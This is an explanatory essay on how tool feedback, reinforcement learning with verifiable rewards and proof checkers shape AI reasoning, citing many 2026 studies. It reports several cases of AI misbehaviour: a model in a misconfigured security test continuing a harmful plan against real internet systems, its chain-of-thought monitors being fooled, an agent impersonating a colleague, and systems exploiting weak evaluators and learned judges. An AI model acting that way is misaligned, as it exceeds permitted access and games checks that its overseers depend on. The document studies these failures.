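A tool can give a model feedback without a person having to read each answer. The usual way of connecting a language model to tools goes back to ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model writes some reasoning, chooses an action such as running a search or a program, and receives the result as text before it continues reasoning.

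Suppose a company asks a model to write a program that counts the days between an invoice and its payment.

1. The model reasons that 03/04/2026 means March 4, as it would in the United States.
2. It writes the program and runs the company's test, which uses the dates 03/04/2026 and 05/04/2026 and expects the answer 2.
3. It observes that the program returned 61.
4. It works out that there are 61 days from March 4 to May 4 but only two from April 3 to April 5, so the company must write the day first. It changes how the program reads dates and runs the test again.

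Rereading the program would probably not have exposed this mistake, because the code was correct for American dates. Whoever wrote the test supplied the missing information. If the model had written its own test, it would probably have set 61 as the correct answer, and the faulty program would have passed.

This limitation shows up in real software. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three programming agents 200 bugs from open-source projects to repair and varied how freely the agents could run code. The official tests, which decided whether a repair worked, were run only at the end. For the two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, the success rate was 1.25 percentage points higher when they could run code without limit than when they couldn't run it at all, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one comparison,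 Claude Code repaired 63% of the bugs without running code and 64% with it, and the ban cut its token use by 56%.

The commercial agents made only one edit in most of their attempts, whether they succeeded or failed, so test results often didn't lead to further edits. When these agents failed, between 81% and 100% of their faulty repairs had passed the checks they chose to run.

The models might have reproduced some repairs from their training data. To test this, Lin and colleagues included an older open model that had finished training before one of the two bug collections appeared. It repaired 10% of the bugs whether or not it could run code. That makes memorization a less likely explanation, though such a weak model may not have been able to use the feedback.

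A model also gains little from running a program if it can already predict the result. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes QualityFlow, a system in which a model reasons through a program without running it and predicts whether it will pass its tests. On short programming problems, its predictions had a precision and recall above 98%. Execution should help more when the result depends on information the model lacks, such as a company's date format or the behaviour of an unfamiliar machine. Lin and colleagues' results come from well-known Python projects, so they probably understate the value of execution in such cases. Their results also concern feedback during a single task, not the use of program tests to train a model.

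### When a model ignores the evidence

Feedback is useful only if it changes what the model does. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by multi-agent AI systems and found that 72% contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. The study covered only failures, and a language model annotated them, so the figures don't show how often agents ignore evidence in general. But they do show that many of these failures were not due to a lack of information.

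Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a file location. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Two of the results it received contained the information it needed to notice the mistake.

The same problem occurs in scientific tasks. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent trying to identify a molecule from its spectrum. The agent's proposed structure should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. The agent noted the discrepancy and submitted the structure anyway.

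In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents ran experiments to diagnose a hidden fault. About 24% of the experiments they chose could distinguish the true fault from an alternative, compared with 19% of experiments chosen at random. The agents still found useful evidence in nearly every session, but they made little use of it, even though they typically ran 16 more experiments afterwards.

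The way a tool presents its output can also affect an agent's answer. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents answered questions using a water chemistry simulator. Some received its report directly, while others got a table of contents and looked up the parts they wanted. The two groups calculated the correct value about equally often, but those with the table of contents gave that value as their answer less often.

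Anthropic examined a more serious failure in September 2026. During a cybersecurity test, its model Claude Mythos 5 was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the session, without the surrounding context, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the session, the model clearly identified such signs in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions, and for 72% it described the results as part of the simulation.

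That comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Anthropic asked the copies whether the results looked real, whereas the original model had to raise the question itself. The original also had a good reason to expect a simulation at first. Anthropic got better evidence from a further experiment, in which it replayed the session from just before the model committed to a harmful plan and added stronger signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model said the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued with the plan about as often as before. It reliably abandoned the plan only when a tool result included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet.

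The model's own earlier text seems to have been part of the problem. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems the model was allowed to touch, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic suspects that this tendency to continue also affected how the model interpreted new evidence. It found less bias in the reasoning of its more recent models, and its experiments suggest that additional alignment training may have helped.

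One remedy is to have a separate model read the evidence, which Wang and colleagues list among the controls that could have caught many of the failures in their study. But the second model should see the tool results, not just the first model's reasoning. Anthropic found that monitors reading Claude Mythos 5's chain of thought would have missed the incident, because they accepted its reasoning that the surroundings were simulated.

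Developers can also train models to use feedback better. In Shi, Chen and colleagues' *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, a model attempts a task, receives feedback from the environment, writes down what went wrong and tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, the model is trained to produce that behaviour from the original task alone. Shi and colleagues report that this beat standard reinforcement learning, especially when the model had few instructions and had to discover the rules by acting. The method needs an environment whose feedback distinguishes better attempts from worse ones.

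## Training on problems whose answers can be checked

A failed test can help a model repair one program, but the model may make the same mistake in the next conversation unless its weights change. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, uses the results of checks to change the weights. One round works like this:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem.
2. A program gives each solution a reward, usually 1 if the final answer matches the answer key or the code passes its tests, and 0 if not.
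3. Training adjusts the weights so that the better solutions become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The round then repeats with other problems and the updated model. The program checks only the answer, so the model can reach it by any reasoning.

### One update, step by step

The best-known way to do the third step is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem:

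advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so before the division each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, gives +1.73 and −0.58.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
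|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training then raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. A cap limits how much a single update can gain from changing any token's probability, and a small penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. PPO, an older method, also needs a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory.

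Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a model makes an arithmetic error, corrects it and gets the right answer, training reinforces the error along with the correction.

When all eight attempts fail, the average is 0 and so is every advantage, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all eight 92% of the time. Even with 16 attempts, it will get no correct answer 85% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model most needs to learn from such hard problems to go beyond what it can already do.

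### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) made RLVR standard. The company used GRPO to train a base model with 671 billion weights, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model received rewards for matching answer keys, passing program tests, and keeping its reasoning separate from its answer. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. Over 10,400 steps, the model made about 5.3 million attempts, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days.

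The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised this to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the average human competitor's. The reward depended only on the answer and the format, but the model's solutions also became much longer, and it more often checked its work and tried other approaches.

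R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, further rounds of training, and models trained to score its answers for helpfulness and safety. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and did better than 96% of human competitors on the programming-contest site Codeforces. But it did worse than R1-Zero on a set of difficult science questions (71.5% against 75.8%) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). Making the reasoning more readable may have made the model somewhat less accurate. DeepSeek found a slight loss of accuracy when it rewarded the model for sticking to one language.

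R1-Zero's reasoning built on what its base model had already learned. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The company says this text enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

Other developers quickly adopted the method and produced variants of GRPO. In October 2026, *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* described RLVR as a cornerstone of language model training after the base stage. DeepSeek had made little use of RLVR for software engineering because the tests took too long to run, but training on program tests is now routine. Researchers are also adapting RLVR to agents that take many actions before they get a result.

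### Does RLVR add ability?

R1-Zero may have learned to solve problems that its base model could not, or it may have become more reliable at problems the base model could sometimes solve. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If training lets a model solve new problems, the trained model should stay ahead of its base model even when both get hundreds of attempts.

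Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised first-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

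A model that makes hundreds of attempts might get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models solved. The base model solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them it reached the answer through valid reasoning at least once. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

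Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, using the average of the −log p penalty from the base model's original training. The trained model's solutions resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write. This is weaker evidence because it comes from only two problems.

Distillation, which trains a small model on solutions written by a stronger one, by contrast improved results at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation can add new patterns of reasoning, while current RLVR mostly makes existing ones more likely. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, so the choice of algorithm doesn't seem to explain the finding about RLVR.

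This test has to define ability by some number of attempts, which makes its results hard to interpret. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, and a language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts and RLVR raises this to one in two. With 256 attempts, solving the problem would almost certainly count as a new ability. With ten million, it would count as an ability the base model already had, even though nobody could have used the base model to solve the problem in practice.

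Later studies of small models have given mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found the same pattern as Yue and colleagues in two models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with 1 billion weights through 13 stages of training on GSM8K. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. The pass@256 figures come from 128 problems, so that increase is only about three problems.

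Bangera and Gupta nevertheless side with Yue and colleagues. They planted arithmetic mistakes in the model's solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers worked about equally well at every stage of training they examined, which suggests that training didn't give the model a clearer internal representation of a mistake. But the earliest version they examined had already been through 200 steps of RLVR, so the study can't show what changed during those steps.

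### Why pass@256 can fall while a model learns

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 is about

1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ ≈ 1

Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied, which hurts its performance on other problems. Most ordinary RLVR updates are of this kind. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 epochs on a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth epoch and the last, first-attempt accuracy on two harder sets of problems rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

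After this training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it could no longer solve a larger number that the base model had solved. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average will still fail all 256 about 37% of the time.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives better evidence. They updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 on difficult problems rose above the base model's. This was possible because each wrong attempt earned −1, so the model could still learn to avoid what it had tried. Under GRPO, eight failures would have had no effect. The experiment shows that RLVR doesn't have to narrow what a model can solve, though the base model might also have solved the new problems with more attempts.

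### Combining small skills

A model that can do every step of a long problem may still almost never solve the whole problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Raising its success rate on each step to 70% increases that probability to 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

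To test this, Wang and colleagues invented four systems of symbolic algebra that the models could not have seen. In one, loosely based on the Enigma machine, the model combines two sets of three letters by adding their positions in the alphabet, starting from A = 0 and wrapping round after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The researchers trained the models only on single operations, then tested them on problems with two to five operations in a row.

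Before training, a model had failed some problems in all 128 attempts. After training, it solved 22.6% of them at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of 60% on that group. It had never trained on a longer solution, so it couldn't have memorised one.

This is strong evidence that practice on easy parts can make harder combinations possible, but weaker evidence against Yue and colleagues, because the base model may already have had a small chance of solving those combinations. A model with a 0.3⁵ chance of success per attempt has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 99% chance in 2,000. Wang and colleagues say that RLVR may not provide new knowledge, and count the ability to combine steps reliably as the new capability.

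The accuracy of each step matters a great deal in long arguments. Raising it from 90% to 99% in the earlier example of a 50-step proof would raise the success rate from about one attempt in 200 to about three in five. But the method needs problems that break down into steps a program can check, and somebody has to know which steps the model should practise. The Llama and Gemma models in the study also became worse at some operations they had already mastered, because the training maximised average reward and did not protect each skill separately.

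### Curricula that go past the base model's limit

Cai, Fang and colleagues tried to use the problems from which GRPO learns nothing. They let a model attempt each training problem up to 256 times and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed to succeed. They then chose ten problems it had rarely solved and ten it had never solved, and had a teacher model write solutions. After training on these 20 solutions, the model went through ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran the whole cycle three times.

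Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts. After training with the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 they had solved before, leaving 350 unsolved.

These results show that a starting model's pass@256 is not a fixed limit. They don't show that reinforcement learning alone can exceed it, because the teacher's solutions brought in outside information. Yue and colleagues had already found that such solutions can add ability. The study had no comparison group that received the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so the contribution of each is unclear.

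The effects of ordinary RLVR also varied widely between models. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 from 23.3% to 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH-500. An average change near zero can therefore include large gains and losses.

### A few decisions the base model would not make

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) examined where in a solution the improvement comes from, using a base model with 4 billion weights and a version of it trained with GRPO. Training had raised first-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

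Zhang and colleagues then had the two models write solutions together. At each token, they compared the models' top choices. They used the trained model's choice if the two differed and otherwise let the base model write the token. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but accuracy reached 18.4%, a gain 90.5% as large as the one from training.

The average solution was about 6,200 tokens long, so 4% is about 250 token choices, and each one affects everything the base model writes afterwards. The first was always "Alright", the word the trained model used to begin its solutions. Making the base model begin with that word alone raised its accuracy to 13.2%, and this increase accounted for 35% of the improvement. The base model had often started calculating immediately or continued the prompt, and the new opening may have led it into a more careful style.

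The later decisions were harder to imitate. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking something, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut its accuracy to 4.5%. In a sample of successful solutions, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Training seems to have taught the model when to make such changes, which the simple rules could not reproduce.

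Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the base model could match the trained one if sampling favoured whole solutions to which the base model already assigned high probability. This recovered between 18% and 27% of the improvement on MATH-500 and gave no consistent benefit on AIME. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling* similarly found that the technique beats lowering the temperature only when the base model is already fairly well suited to the task. So RLVR does more than raise the probability of solutions that the base model already favours.

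With more attempts, the combined system did best.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead over the base model disappears by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But its decisions helped a more varied model solve more problems, so they were more useful than one would judge from its own pass@256. The combined system's advantage over the base model at 256 attempts could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues add that their results don't establish that RLVR creates solutions the base model could never have written.

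Their figures also suggest that part of the benefit in the curriculum study may have come from teaching models to finish their answers in the expected form. They measured first-attempt accuracy of about 20% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for the base version of Qwen3-8B, while Cai, Fang and colleagues recorded 0% for Qwen3-8B before training, though the two teams used different settings.

Yue and colleagues are probably right that ordinary RLVR on small open models mostly makes existing steps more reliable. Their view of the base model as an upper bound is less well supported, since the 2026 studies show that pass@256 can rise and that reliable steps can combine into solutions a model almost never found before. None of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion weights, and the largest developers train much bigger models, where the balance between improving reliability and finding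 new solutions could be different.

This dispute matters less than it may seem to whether AI can surpass human reasoning. A base model's rare solutions can include some that no person has written. If a check can identify those solutions and training can make them common, the model could surpass human performance even if RLVR never adds anything the base model couldn't produce.

### Right answers with unsound reasoning

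RLVR usually rewards only the final answer, so a model can improve without its written reasoning contributing much to the improvement. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, April 2026) introduced two measures of this.

One is causal importance, which measures whether the reasoning affects the answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability p_k that it gives its original answer. They compare this with the probability after the full reasoning, p_T:

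causal importance = average over k of D(p_k, p_T)

where D measures how far apart the two probabilities are. A value near zero means that the model would have given the same answer without the reasoning.

The other measure is sufficiency, which tests whether somebody else could reach the answer from the reasoning. The researchers remove the answer from the text and give the rest to a second model, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the second model gives the same answer both times.

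Yu and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on 40 kinds of puzzle. Training generally improved accuracy, but the causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 of them and its sufficiency fell on 17. In one task, the model had to apply a series of operations to a grid of numbers. It got better at this while its written reasoning shrank to a vague plan that never showed the intermediate grids.

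They then trained the model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, this worked about as well as training with reasoning, with accuracy roughly 5 percentage points higher on average. On the other tasks, training with reasoning led by 18 points.

An answer with a low score may be neither wrong nor a guess, because the network may have worked it out internally before writing anything. Invalid reasoning can also score high, since the second model can fill in missing steps and an argument can lead clearly to an answer through a false claim. The two measures show whether people can learn how the model got its answer by reading its reasoning, which matters to anyone who wants to monitor the model.

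Yu and colleagues found two remedies. The first, used on eight tasks with very low scores, was to train the model on 64 examples of a stronger model's reasoning before RLVR. After RLVR, causal importance was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the examples, and sufficiency was about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. The second was to add either measure to the reward, which improved the reasoning without needing the examples and left accuracy about the same.

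Other studies have looked for mistakes in the reasoning itself. In *GRACE* (2026), a set of tests in which models reason about a supplied text, 49.5% of solutions with at least one step unfaithful to the text still reached the correct answer. Sometimes the model ignored the text and relied on a memorised fact that happened to agree with the answer key.

In mathematics, serious mistakes behind right answers seem to be less common. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had several models examine solutions to the 2026 AIME by Nemotron 3 Super, which got 80% of its answers right. The jury found that solutions with right answers averaged about one defect, but only 0.17 fatal defects, compared with 2.31 fatal defects for solutions with wrong answers.

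*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) looked more closely at 24 solutions that combined a right answer with an error. In eight, the model had been exploring an idea or later corrected itself. Seven errors were in side remarks, and seven were miscalculations that didn't affect the requested conclusion. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for the answer. In one of these, about how a mute on a violin's bridge changes the instrument's vibrations, the model correctly said that a certain frequency falls but gave the wrong reason.

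Checking answers against a key doesn't distinguish a lucky answer from one reached by sound reasoning, so GRPO gives both the same advantage. Lucky answers act like a verifier's random errors, and their effects tend to average out over many problems. A shortcut that works on every training problem but fails elsewhere acts like a loophole, so training can reinforce it.

### Scoring each step

Training can reward good reasoning steps as well as correct answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, published in 2023 by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, is the best-known early comparison of the two approaches. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers used these labels to train a model that scores each step. They trained another model only on whether final answers were correct. When choosing among many solutions to the same problem, the step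 scorer picked a correct one 78% of the time and the answer scorer 72%.

Step scores also help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions caused a result. If a solution has 40 steps and goes wrong at the twelfth, GRPO penalises all 40 equally, while a step scorer could avoid penalising the first eleven.

Human labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to do without them. One is to stop a solution after a given step, let the model finish it many times, and count how often it succeeds. But this measures how easily the model can recover from a step rather than whether the step is correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) instead learns step scores from final answers alone, by assuming that a solution is only as good as its worst step. Suppose four steps have scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. Their average is 0.74, although the third step has probably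 ruined the solution. Taking the lowest score gives 0.2. The assumption is less reliable when the final answer is right, because a solution can contain a false step and still reach the right answer.

The main drawback is that a step scorer is usually a learned judge. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a trade-off between outcome rewards, which are reliable if the verifier is good but don't show which steps helped, and step rewards, which are more informative but can be biased and gamed. DeepSeek avoided learned judges when it trained R1 on reasoning problems because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training.

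Outcome rewards therefore remain the basis of RLVR, and researchers mostly use step scores to supplement them. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (November 2026) notes that specially trained step scorers have done worse than ordinary language models given suitable instructions on problems unlike the scorers' training data. Its method takes step scores from a general-purpose model not trained for scoring and adds them to the advantage computed from the outcome. This doesn't remove the difficulty, despite the paper's title, because the scores are still one model's judgment of another's work.

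Step scores also bring back some of the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton wanted to avoid. A judge trained on human solutions may penalise a strange step that would have led to a correct answer. It may also discourage useful exploration, such as trying an idea that turns out to be false. Formal proof largely avoids this problem, because a proof checker accepts any valid step, even one that looks strange to a mathematician.

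## Discoveries checked by proof software and program tests

Mathematics supplies the strongest evidence so far that AI can go past human reasoning with the help of a check. In autumn 2026 AI models settled several problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and the proof checker Lean accepted formal proofs of the results. These successes support the argument for learning from outcomes only if a proof checker helped to train the models or steer their search, rather than just testing the finished proofs.

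### How a proof checker works

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements. Each statement A is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, some statement B and "B implies A". Lean uses a different formal system, but the idea is similar. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
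  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line is the statement. Given any two claims, p and q, and some evidence h that both are true, there is evidence for "q and p". The second line is the proof. Lean stores evidence for "p and q" as a pair, so h.1 is the evidence for p and h.2 is the evidence for q. The proof puts them into a new pair in the opposite order.

Lean's kernel works out that this new pair is evidence for "q and p", and accepts the proof because that matches the first line. If the author had written ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, the kernel would have got "p and q" and rejected the proof. It checks a million-line proof the same way, one small match at a time.

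Authors usually build on Mathlib, Lean's shared library, rather than starting from the axioms. Mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Formal proofs used to be very slow to write. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. Individual mathematicians can now use AI to formalise their own papers too, as *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes.

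### What "checked in Lean" leaves open

The formal statement can differ from the one the author meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement, but nobody could prove it. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because if a slip in a definition makes a hard statement trivially true, an AI can prove it easily and appear to have made a breakthrough.

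An expert can read a short statement quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most exotic groups on the list. Buzzard thinks the best evidence for the statement's correctness is that Axiom's system proved it. If one of the groups were defined incorrectly, the list would probably be incomplete and the theorem false.

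Buzzard proposes four questions for any AI-written Lean proof:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

The last possibility is real, because Lean has had a bug of this kind. Compiling can also take a lot of computing power. Buzzard needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

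OpenAI's October 2026 release shows why the first question matters. It included Lean code for 290 theorems, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, the code covered only one of the corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the main result. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code.

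A formal proof can also be correct when the written argument beside it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked for a Lean version. The faulty proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted a different proof from the one the researchers had supplied.

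### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the clearest example of an AI system trained with a proof checker. Thomas Hubert and colleagues described the method in *Nature* in November 2025.

1. **Translation.** A language model turned about a million problems in ordinary mathematical language into roughly 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem.
2. **Search.** Lean displays what remains to be proved. A neural network suggests tactics, which are commands that change this goal, and estimates how much work will be left. A tree search like AlphaZero's then explores the most promising tactics.
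3. **Learning.** The system tries to prove or disprove each statement. When Lean accepts a result, training makes the network more likely to choose the tactics that led to it.
4. **Training at test time.** For a very hard problem, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases and simpler versions. AlphaProof then repeats the search and learning on these variants before it returns to the original.

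Translation errors did little harm in training because the system could still practice on a mistranslated problem, and Lean could still check proofs of it correctly. The search also has to allow for tactics that split a goal into parts. For example, to prove that n(n + 1) is always even, the system can treat even and odd values of n separately, but it must prove both cases.

A model learns nothing from a problem it always fails, a difficulty that also affects GRPO. Training at test time addresses this because AlphaProof may be able to solve some variants of the problem and learn from Lean's checks of those attempts. For example, a system that can't prove a claim about all whole numbers might first prove it for even numbers and find that most of the argument carries over.

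In July 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof worked under easier conditions than the contestants did. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof spent up to three days on a problem, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

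A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard within the contestants' time limit. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language and did not use Lean, so a model could solve olympiad problems without a proof checker during its search. Proof checkers became more necessary in 2026, when AI began to produce proofs that were too long or too numerous for people to check.

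### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for programs instead of proofs. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is another program that runs each candidate and gives it a score. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It selects some of the best programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
2. A language model proposes changes to one of them.
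3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The system keeps the program if it scores well or adds useful variety.

One of the problems AlphaEvolve worked on was Wei's example of fitting eleven hexagons of side one into the smallest possible hexagon. A candidate program outputs the positions of the hexagons. The evaluator rejects any arrangement in which they overlap and measures the outer hexagon needed for each remaining arrangement. AlphaEvolve reduced the best known side length from 3.943 to 3.931. The evaluator can confirm that this arrangement works, but not that it is the best possible.

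The check guides the search and the collection of programs improves, but the language model learns nothing lasting because its weights stay the same throughout.

In its best-known result, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of numbers using 48 multiplications, even when the entries are complex numbers. The method taught in schools takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4-by-4 grid as a 2-by-2 grid of 2-by-2 grids and using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49.

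A method that multiplies k-by-k grids with r multiplications also works on larger grids, because their entries can themselves be grids. The number of steps then grows as n raised to the power

log r / log k

This exponent is about 2.807 for 49 multiplications and 2.792 for 48. Mathematicians had already reached about 2.37 by other methods, so AlphaEvolve's method set a record for small grids but not for the exponent.

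Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. AlphaEvolve's main advantage was that a small team could use it in many areas at once.

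AlphaEvolve also exploited weak evaluators. Terence Tao, who worked on the project, said it could place several points almost on top of one another if the evaluator allowed for rounding errors. The team had to write stricter evaluators to rule out such solutions.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether the speed of a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that the speed can grow in this way.

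The breakdown happens in a vortex that spirals inward, becoming longer, thinner and faster while its energy stays finite. An outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine explains that researchers had sometimes produced abnormal behavior in fluids by choosing forces that weren't smooth. The prize problem requires a smooth force, and OpenAI's meets this condition.

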